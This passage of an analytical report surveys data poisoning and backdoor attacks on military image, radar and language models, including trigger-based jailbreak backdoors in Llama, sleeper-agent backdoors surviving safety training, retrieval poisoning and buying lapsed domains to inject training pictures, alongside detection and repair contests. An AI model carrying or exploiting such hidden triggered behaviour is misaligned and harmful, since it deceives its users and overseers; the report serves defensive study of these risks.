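The original experiments gave the attacker unrealistic advantages. Some used outdated networks. The retraining often reused pictures from the first round of training, which a real developer would seldom do. Developers also routinely flip and crop pictures at random during training to add variety. Adding this step alone cut the success rate of feature collision from 92 to 51 per cent and that of the convex polytope attack from 88 to 19 per cent. Some poisoned pictures were also conspicuous, and one picture of a cat was unrecognisable.

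When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the target photograph with its mirror image, the feature collision attack worked 7 per cent of the time. This may be the most telling result for battlefield use. An armoured vehicle never looks exactly the same twice, so an attack tied to one photograph is of little use for hiding it.

Some attacks in the benchmark succeeded often enough to be a concern. When the attacker knew which model the developer was going to retrain, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85 per cent of the time on one collection of pictures and every time on a second. Defence developers often start from public models, so an attacker could plausibly know which one. But the poison in these trials was in the smaller dataset used for retraining, which is the one a military project would guard. When the model was trained from scratch, Witches' Brew succeeded 26 per cent of the time on the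 first collection and 32 per cent on the second, which is a serious risk if the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The benchmark also did not include attacks like BadNets, which put an obvious mark on training examples and give them false labels. These remain the easiest attacks to carry out wherever nobody checks the labels.

### Vehicles seen from above and by radar

The early experiments on overhead imagery concerned places rather than vehicles. A survey, *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), describes one in which researchers added marked satellite pictures with false labels to the training data of a standard image classifier, and illustrates the method with land-use pictures. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) made the mark harder to see by splitting pictures into coarse and fine detail and blending in only the coarse part of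 the image used as the mark.

Finding a tank in a wide aerial picture is harder than classifying the whole picture, because the model has to draw a box around each object and name it. An attacker can therefore try to make the model name an object wrongly, put a box in the wrong place, produce many false detections or miss an object.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested a backdoor attack on a model that recognises military vehicles. They had to assemble their own collection of pictures because so few are publicly available. They assumed that an attacker could alter both pictures and labels in an open dataset that nobody inspects in full. The attack, a modified version of an earlier one called BadDet, pastes a patterned square into training pictures. An opponent could later fix the same pattern to a real tank or building. The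 backdoor worked only when a substantial portion of the data was poisoned, which they doubted was practical. Their collection was small and not very varied, so the result is only a first indication of how much data an attacker would need to poison.

Newer attacks may need less favourable conditions. *BadDet+* (2026), published in January, also reports that the earlier attacks had limited practical effect, partly because researchers had tested triggers only in a fixed position on an object, whereas a real sticker could appear anywhere on it. The paper uses one method to make a model either misname objects or miss them, and reports that the backdoors hold up better under realistic training. In April, *DETOUR* (2026) reported backdoors that worked in pictures of one object or several and left detection in clean pictures intact. Its targets included people and motorbikes, so the results provide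 little direct evidence about tanks photographed from several kilometres up.

Researchers have also tested poisoning on models that classify radar images. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes and works at night and through vegetation, but people need special training to read the result, which makes automation attractive. *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for the trigger. The program started with random pixels and noise, then combined and mutated the candidates over many generations. It kept those that fooled the model most often while changing the picture least, subject to a limit on lost accuracy on clean pictures. The attack outperformed five others on six types of model, using pictures of military vehicles from a US collection called MSTAR and of ships from Fudan University.

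The attackers chose triggers that a human would hardly notice in the finished picture. To use one in the field, an opponent would have to alter the radar echoes so that processing them produced the same faint pattern, which is much harder than sticking something on a vehicle. The MSTAR pictures are also easy to classify because the vehicles are centred and the pictures are cropped around them. Unpoisoned models can classify them with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

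*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) considers poisoning in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their pictures. Each trains on its own data and sends in only the changes to the model's parameters. A malicious or compromised partner can therefore plant a backdoor without the others seeing a poisoned picture. The paper is mainly about defence, but an alliance would face this problem if its members trained a recognition model together without sharing their radar pictures.

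In March 2026, *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* applied the idea to radio. The attack targets a model that recognises how a signal encodes its data, which can help to identify the equipment transmitting it. The attacker alters the strength of some signals before they reach the transmitter's amplifier, which then distorts them in a characteristic way. This distortion serves as the trigger, so the attacker can insert it without breaking into the receiver. In the published experiment, however, the attackers also changed the labels and trained the model themselves, and false labels cannot be sent by radio.

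### What RAND tested

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), written for the RAND Corporation, is the best-known sceptical study from a military perspective. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. The study tested only evasion attacks, not poisoning, though readers sometimes apply its conclusion to attacks against AI in general.

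| Model under attack | What RAND altered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier of everyday pictures | Pixels, digitally | Accuracy fell from 73% to 8% if the attacker knew everything about the model, and to 18% if the attacker knew nothing |
| Three vehicle detectors watching a Jeep by drone | Digital patches, then printed ones on the Jeep and along its route | Digital patches cut detection to almost nothing; printed ones stopped working above about 100 feet |
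| Radar detector for ten vehicle types | Simulated reflectors, one foot wide, on the vehicles | Detection score fell from 57 to 32, then recovered to 56 after retraining |
| Speaker identification in Mandarin | Calculated noise, ordinary static, a lower sampling rate or a lower volume | Accuracy fell from 82% to 70%, 56%, 32% and 75% respectively |

The Jeep experiment is the most instructive. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of each detector, and the patches worked almost perfectly when added to pictures by computer. In the desert, they failed once the drone was high enough for the camera to blur the pattern. To work against a surveillance aircraft, the patches might have to be as big as football fields. Recording quality also mattered in the audio tests, where sampling the recording slightly less often did more damage than the sophisticated attack, even though a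 listener could not hear the difference.

Some of these findings also apply to backdoors. A trigger on a vehicle's roof must be visible in the image, so height, angle and resolution limit it just as they limit a patch. The reflectors no longer misled RAND's radar detector once it had trained on examples of them, and a developer who finds a trigger may be able to retrain a model in the same way.

Much of RAND's pessimism comes from how hard it is to find a pattern that fools a model without having a copy of it. This difficulty applies less to poisoning, because a poisoner can choose the pattern. They could pick something large and simple and include it in the training pictures at many sizes.

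RAND calculates that if a patch hides a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector will still spot it about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but a planted trigger that stays in view might well produce the same error in frame after frame.

The study also did not test decoys, which make a system detect targets that aren't there, or attacks by an intruder who changes data inside a military network. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that such an intruder could do more destructive things. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original papers had reported only their best examples.

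### A fixed number of documents

Earlier studies of language models had measured poison as a share of the training text, often 0.1 per cent. This was reassuring because larger models are trained on more text, so an attacker would have to write more to poison them. In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

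The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

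Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a few hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during training. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model appears to have for each token. It is low for meaningful text and very high for random text. An increase of 50 after the trigger was enough to make the output noticeably nonsensical.

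With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

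If an attacker had to poison a constant 0.1 per cent of the training data, the largest dataset would require 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in this experiment. The smallest model's dataset would require about 7,000 documents. If 250 are enough for both, a larger dataset helps the attacker, because it draws on more sources that someone could tamper with but requires no more poisoned documents. A larger dataset also makes spot checks nearly useless. If all the documents in the largest dataset were as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing even one of the 250. These calculations do not show how hard it is to get 250 documents into a public collection.

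The number of poisoned examples needed can vary. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poison that made it switch from English to German after the trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, which they varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. But when they put the poison in batches containing nothing else, the attack required about four batches of 1,024 examples each. They suspect that a model has to be trained on the poison in a certain number of separate steps, so concentrating it in a few batches wastes much of it. The backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean one on seven standard tests.

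The fine-tuning experiments tested a more worrying behaviour. The team tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attacker could add examples to the tuning data, as a dishonest contractor might. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. A model tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that carried the trigger and none that lacked it. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95 to 75 per cent, but a model tuned without poisoned examples scored only 50 per cent, so the poison did not cause the fall.

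OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when the team tuned it through the company's public service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve they fitted to these results is

$$\text{success rate}=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ now stands for the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, a hundredfold increase in $n$ requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Other formulas would fit the data too, so the curve is a summary of these experiments and a poor guide beyond them. The number also depended on how fast the model learned. With 1,000 examples in total, it ranged from 20 at the fastest setting to 90 at the slowest.

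No model in the pre-training experiments had more than 13 billion parameters, while the range Lohn gave in 2020 already reached hundreds of billions. The trend was flat across a twentyfold increase in model size, which is good evidence but does not show what would happen with a thousandfold increase.

Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. An intelligence service would more likely want a model to leave one company out of its reports, or to recommend a bad supply route when a certain unit is involved. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour requires more poisoned documents. Kaneko's experiments suggest that complexity matters at least for the trigger, since the models learned the simple secret rule but not the complicated one. In the 2026 work on certifying language models, the attack on preference data often failed in one setting even with 10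 per cent of the data poisoned. That attack targeted a different stage of training and had a different goal, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about 250 documents, but it does make it risky to quote that number for every kind of poisoning.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

To matter to anyone who uses the finished product, a backdoor planted in pre-training has to survive fine-tuning and the other later stages.

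Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly and unpredictably. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia at least 1,700 more training steps without poison, and the switch to German became less reliable but did not disappear. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though every version had worked almost perfectly at first. When they put the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning instead, a long run of clean examples brought the success rate down to nearly zero. Poison at the end worked well if it included at least 100 examples. An attacker who can choose would therefore rather reach the last dataset than the first, but the last is usually smaller and better guarded.

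Training aimed at the bad behaviour is much more effective. The team wrote German questions with English answers and trained the poisoned models on them. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with 100 it worked less than 30 per cent of the time. For Pythia, 2,000 examples cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. The defenders did not need to know the trigger, but they did know that the bad behaviour involved German. A ministry that suspects that a model has been poisoned, but does not know what the bad behaviour is, could not write such a dataset.

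Souly and colleagues discuss two earlier studies with differing results. In one, from 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived both of the usual later stages, training on sample answers and training on preferences. A backdoor that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. A plausible explanation is that safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests but none that deal with gibberish. If so, the backdoors most likely to last are those that no developer thought to train against, which is a concern for military uses.

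The other study, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in the same year, planted backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family. The backdoors survived standard later training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. But the researchers inserted them by fine-tuning, with full control over the model, which may root a backdoor more deeply than a few hundred web pages would. None of these experiments followed a large model from a few hundred poisoned documents through a complete commercial training process, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate such an attack from end to end.

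### Planting documents for a model to look up

Retrieval poisoning avoids the problem of persistence because the attacker does not alter the model's training. A system that answers questions from a store of documents first searches the store for passages that match the question, then gives them to the language model. A planted document must look relevant enough for the search to select it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer.

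Wei Zou and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *PoisonedRAG*. Their attacker chose a question and a false answer, and could add documents to the store but not remove any. Five planted documents per question were enough to produce the false answer about 90 per cent of the time, in stores holding millions of texts. As with pre-training, the size of the collection gave little protection, because the search selects only a handful of texts and the planted documents only have to dominate that handful.

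The attack should not change answers to unrelated questions, so a general accuracy test would probably miss it. But the attacker has to guess what people will ask, which is easy for "Who commands this brigade?" and much harder for an analyst's long and specific query.

Maven cross-references open sources with classified databases, and the experiment applies mainly to the open sources. An adversary can publish a web page about an air base without breaking into any system. The experiment did not reproduce the design choices that determine whether Maven would select that page and how it would weigh the page against a conflicting classified record.

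### From the laboratory to a guarded system

In these experiments, researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves and then measure its effect. The experiments establish that models readily learn a planted association and that ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to find it. These findings should hold for any military model trained on poisoned data, but the experiments don't measure how likely a model is to be trained on it. An attacker targeting a defence ministry may spend most of their effort getting the data into the training set.

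An outsider who publishes pictures or text can poison only the public part of the supply chain, and the poison must survive any retraining the military does. In the BadNets experiment, the effect was weaker after retraining, and it caused general errors on Swedish traffic signs rather than a mistake the attacker chose. A dishonest supplier has better access and can deliver the finished model with a backdoor tuned to survive retraining. An insider who labels the military's own pictures could corrupt the last dataset used in training, which is the most effective one to poison, but might have to corrupt a large share of it if TNO's result is typical.

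*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for an attacker who can get in, ordinary cyberattacks on the software and machines around a model are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line against many such attacks, and probably most. Cyber defence does much less against poisoned models or image collections that the air force itself chose to download.

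Conditions in the field also limit which triggers an attacker can use. Liezenga and colleagues rule out adding invisible noise to the pictures a deployed model receives, because they consider military cameras and networks too well protected for an enemy to insert it. They also expect testers to notice a model that fails on a whole class of vehicles when no trigger is present. The remaining option is a visible mark on a real object, which must still work at a distance, through dust and from a bad camera angle. A sticker that fools the camera won't be enough if the military also checks what the camera sees against radar or intercepted signals, though this protection is weaker if the same supplier built all the models.

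A defence ministry could measure much of this danger by poisoning a copy of its own model and flying a drone over a marked vehicle. Liezenga and colleagues say that researchers need large, representative collections of military pictures to assess the danger properly. The armed forces that hold such collections could run the experiment themselves, but they would have good reasons not to publish the attack's success rate.

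## Trials of ways to find and remove poison

An armed force that poisons a copy of its own model knows which trigger to test, but someone who buys a finished model or downloads a public dataset does not. They can look for poison in the data before training, in the trained model or in the inputs it receives in use, but only where the supplier gives them access.

### Screening the data

The simplest screen is to have people check a sample of the labels. For an automated screen, a developer trains a provisional model on the suspect data, runs every example through it and records the activity of a late layer as a list of numbers. Within each class, software looks for examples whose numbers lie far from the rest or form a small, separate cluster. Examples of military vehicles with a sticker and a false "civilian" label often form such a cluster, because the model classifies them by the sticker.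 The developer discards the cluster and retrains the model.

This requires the complete training set and enough computing power to train twice. It can miss poison that resembles genuine data, like the harmless code in Lohn's antivirus example. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors triggered by an ordinary feature, such as a red car. The attacker relabels a few real photographs that contain the feature, without altering any pixels. IARPA's *TrojAI SlickSheet* (2024) gives a military example in which an attacker could use a naturally occurring trigger to backdoor a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues.

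The other obstacle is that large language models learn from more text than anyone can read. But screening can fail on smaller datasets too. Reese and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the human ratings used to tune language models could cause harmful behaviour, and simple screens for unusual data did not prevent it.

### Searching a finished model

A buyer who has the model but not its training data can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each label $t$, software looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to pictures of everything else:

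$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_{i}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here the $x_i$ are clean pictures, $p$ is the pattern on the patch and $m$ is a mask that marks which pixels the patch covers. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. It takes a large patch to make a sound model label every truck as a bus. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor leading to that label. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, introduced this comparison.

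The search needs the model's parameters, or weights, and a few clean pictures. For models that locate several objects in each picture, earlier scanners took an average of 50 hours per model. A newer one, ODSCAN, finishes in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. Trigger search works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. It works poorly when several triggers lead to one label or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. One research team built an attack, GRASP, that changes a model to mislead this kind of search.

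Weight analysis is usually quicker and needs no pictures. The defender collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, computes statistics on their weights, such as the largest value and the average in each layer, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The defender then runs the classifier on the new model. Backdoors can be detectable this way because a backdoored model has to assign the attacker's chosen label to a much wider range of inputs than other labels, which can make that label's weights in the final layer unusually large. The method requires reference models similar to the suspect one, and it works less well as models grow and the changes spread over more weights. It also produces only a suspicion score, whereas a successful trigger search gives the defender a trigger to test.

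Defenders can also study a model's internal activity. Researchers tested this in two experiments, but they already knew the triggers, which a buyer would not. In the first, on 40 language models, they averaged each layer's activity on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. Measuring the activity from new inputs along that direction revealed most of the backdoors almost perfectly, usually by the fourth layer. In the second, they broke the activity of each layer of a smaller language model into 16,384 features, some of which matched recognisable ideas such as quantity or music. They compared the features that were active with and without the trigger, the word "playfully", but could not link any of them to the backdoor.

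A method called STRIP checks individual inputs while the model is in use. It blends a suspicious picture with several ordinary ones and compares the model's outputs. The outputs normally vary, but a strong trigger produces the same one each time. STRIP needs no access to the model's weights, but it misses triggers that stop working when the pictures are blended.

### The TrojAI contests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 to test such methods against each other. The programme focused on finished models because agencies often buy models without seeing the training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, teams received a set of labelled models to learn from and submitted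 a detector as sealed software. NIST ran the detector on hidden models, using machines cut off from the internet so that nobody could inspect those models by hand. In later rounds, teams received fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

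| Type of model and date of round | Hidden test models | Weight analysis | Best trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents trained by trial and error, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classification, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
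| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Both methods did badly on the network-traffic models, which sort harmless traffic from the signals that control hijacked computers. A military network defender might use similar models. The poisoned examples in that round had correct labels, and the triggers were in the contents of the data packets.

The perfect score on language models came partly from a scanner called BAIT, which looks for the attacker's planted answer instead of the trigger. An attacker who trains a model to produce a fixed sentence also trains it to follow each word of that sentence with the next. BAIT takes ordinary questions, tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of the answer and records how the model continues. If one starting word leads to the same sentence with high confidence whatever the question, the model is suspect. In a wider test on 125 models,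 including three that BAIT could reach only through OpenAI's service, it scored 0.98 on average, compared with 0.61 for five older methods adapted to the same task.

This result is impressive, but the contest had only 12 hidden models. If six were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean models would still have had a 53 per cent chance of flagging none of them. The backdoors also suited BAIT because each produced a fixed sentence for it to find. A backdoor that leaves one company out of intelligence reports produces no fixed sentence, and neither does one that produces random gibberish, like those in the experiment with 250 documents.

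### Changed conditions

NIST reran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two. Detectors that did well in their own round often did badly in the others, and none of one leading team's detectors for the December 2020 round worked well on the February 2021 models. That team's later detectors worked better on older models. Throughout the programme, detectors remained very sensitive to details that a buyer often does not know, such as how fast the suspect model had learned and what its trigger looked like.

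Backdoors in the language-model round had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers later tested the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with smaller language models, a similar change lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. An attacker who expects many chances to use a trigger might accept a backdoor that sometimes fails, particularly as it needs fewer poisoned examples.

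Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models. A model may learn to associate grass with cows without any tampering, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms persisted throughout the programme, even though the organisers had deliberately built models that were accurate and hard to fool. Models on the open market have not gone through that selection, so false alarms may well be more common there.

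All the weight analysis and most of the trigger searches require the model's weights. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that the researchers had assumed they would have the weights. An agency that uses a commercial language model through a web portal may not have them.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model is expensive, so TrojAI later added contests in repairing models. One repair method is pruning, in which the defender runs clean examples through the model to find neurons that hardly respond. Some of these may respond only to the trigger. The defender deletes them and briefly retrains the model on clean data to restore lost accuracy. Pruning requires access to the model's weights and a small clean dataset, and it fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary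 task.

Unlearning is more precise if the defender has recovered the trigger. The defender adds the trigger to clean examples, labels them correctly and trains the model to ignore it. With triggers found by one text scanner, this cut the attacks' success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. Another method, Selective Amnesia, works even if the trigger is unknown. It trains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that the model forgets both its task and the backdoor, and then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

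Retraining on verified data can mean training the existing model further or training a new one from scratch. Further training sometimes leaves part of the backdoor in place, as the BadNets experiment showed, and a dishonest supplier can in principle build a network whose backdoor survives it. Training from scratch removes whatever was in the old weights, but any poison that verification missed can still affect the new model. It is realistic for a small vehicle classifier but hardly for a large language model.

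Every repair risks making the model worse at its ordinary work. TrojAI combined the two effects in a score called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{C_1}{C_0},$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the model's accuracy on clean inputs. A repair that cuts attack success from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 95 to 76 scores $0.8\times0.8=0.64$.

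After simple pruning of image classifiers, triggers still worked 24 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell to 71 per cent in backdoored models and 51 per cent in models that never had a backdoor. A method that corrected the model's internal activity as each picture came in did much better. Triggers then worked 7 per cent of the time, and accuracy stayed at 96 per cent or higher. However, this method was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. In a related test, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the attack's success rate from 18 to 29 per cent.

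Attempts to remove backdoors from language models had poor results. On a leaderboard from December 2024, the top entry left triggers working 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the example program that NIST gave entrants as a template. The entry that weakened the backdoors most reduced this to 41 per cent, but its models scored 25 per cent on a four-choice general-knowledge exam, no better than chance, while the example program's models scored 59 per cent.

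Anti-BAD, a contest that began in November 2025, gave entrants backdoored models to repair, and its results were more encouraging. The top entry scored higher overall than reference models trained without a backdoor, which scored 87.45. Even a simple weighted average of the backdoored models scored 81.15. Averaging can dilute a backdoor that the other models lack, but an agency often can't use this method because it has only one model from one supplier.

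In April 2026, Hershkovitz judged that detection and defence "remain weak relative to the scale of the problem". He argued that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small distortions, and that repair methods are immature. His view is too gloomy for small, specialised models when the defender has similar models for comparison and the backdoor works reliably, but it seems about right for large language models. The best scanner is very good at finding one kind of backdoor, and TrojAI tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues call today's largest models an unsolved security challenge, despite perfect scores on their leaderboard.

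### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90 per cent of poisoned models but also flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of flagged models that are poisoned is

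$$\frac{90}{90+4{,}995}\approx 1.8\ \text{per cent}.$$

An agency that buys 1,000 models would therefore expect about 51 alarms, 50 of them false. Rejecting every flagged model would waste about 50 sound ones, and accusing their suppliers would be worse. A clean result is still useful because it lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

| Share of models poisoned | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
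|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 49% |

The sensible response to an alarm is a slower test of a different kind. Requiring a second detector to agree would raise the poisoned share of flagged models to about 24 per cent, if it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's. More poisoned models would also get through, because the two detectors would both flag only 81 per cent of them. Real detectors may make the same mistakes, for instance by reacting to the same natural shortcut. Combining detectors from different TrojAI teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that their mistakes differed at least partly. Weight analysis could serve as a quick first screen, followed by a trigger search on the models it flags.

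A very low false-alarm rate is hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester needs to check about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 models, and only about half of the programme's models were clean.

An agency should not read a detector's output as the probability that a model is poisoned. In one round, a team got the best result on an earlier scoring rule, which penalized confident mistakes, by limiting its detector's outputs to 0 and 0.92.

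Nobody knows what share of the models offered to defence ministries is poisoned. The table's last row might apply to models from an anonymous uploader or from a project that a hostile intelligence service has targeted. An alarm about one of these models deserves far more attention than the same alarm about a model from a well-guarded laboratory, so it helps to know where a model came from before scanning it.

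### What a signature proves

A digital signature can answer part of that question. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the model or dataset and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The buyer computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered even one weight or label since the signing, the check fails.

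Signing models is a good defence against tampering on the way to the buyer. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. The attacker cannot sign the altered model with the original publisher's key, so a buyer who knows which key to expect can detect the substitution.

A signature does not prove that the contents were true or safe when the publisher signed them. If an annotator labelled a fighter jet "passenger jet" before the data was signed, the signature protects that false label too. A dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model, and an intruder inside an honest supplier's systems can get malicious files signed. In the SolarWinds intrusion, the malicious update carried the company's valid signature.

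In a fuller provenance record, the people who collected, labelled and trained on the data each sign for what they received and passed on. The record still relies on their honesty, but it makes an investigation easier. If a labelling firm is found to be compromised, the agency can find every model that used the firm's work and retrain them without it. Reese and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with filtering of inputs and monitoring of models in use, because no single safeguard is enough.

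### From contests to fielded systems

TrojAI tested models in isolation. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has two programmes that deal more directly with military use. One, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began with evasion attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD* page. GARD produced Armory, a test bed on which developers can run the same attack against different defences and repeat the result. Armory uses a software toolbox that covers poisoning as well as evasion (DARPA, 2021).

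DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had given defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The office could then test defences on its own models, but the handover does not show how many attacks those defences stop.

The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to find out what attackers can do to systems already in the field. DARPA says nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield systems therefore "remain largely unknown". SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that he wants to know how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

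The planned tests are much closer to military conditions than TrojAI's. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a ground vehicle with colour cameras and laser ranging, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors, and DARPA will vary how much the team knows about the system. AFCEA reports that after four months of planning, the first operational phase will last nine months and include four exercises, with repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

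Companies were still joining the programme in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced one worth $4 million in May. Kitware's contract includes field tests and lasts two years, so its work may continue into 2028.

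## Poisoning observed outside the laboratory

TrojAI's organisers knew which of their models had backdoors because they had planted them. In a real case, an investigator has to find out who planted the suspect material, whether a system took it in and whether it changed an answer. Most reported cases offer good evidence on only one or two of these points. Some are demonstrations, in which researchers show that they could tamper with the data but do not do so. Others are attempts, in which somebody publishes material that seems meant for models. Proving an effect requires showing that the material changed what a working system did.

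### Buying addresses in a dataset

The laboratory experiments skip the step of getting poisoned examples into training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little money could do this, one through abandoned web addresses and one through Wikipedia.

Abandoned addresses matter because people share very large image collections as lists of web addresses. The five billion pictures in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes. Storing them is expensive, and copying them raises copyright and privacy problems, so the publisher releases only the addresses, each with a caption. Every developer downloads the pictures from those addresses and may receive a different picture from the one the publisher saw.

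Website owners rent their domain names, and a name lapses when its owner stops paying. Anyone can then rent it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The new owner cannot change the captions but can look for addresses whose captions suit an attack. For instance, an address captioned "army truck" could supply a picture of a bus.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which lapsed ones were for sale. The table shows six of the datasets. The last two columns are minimum figures.

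| Dataset | Pictures listed | Share on lapsed domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

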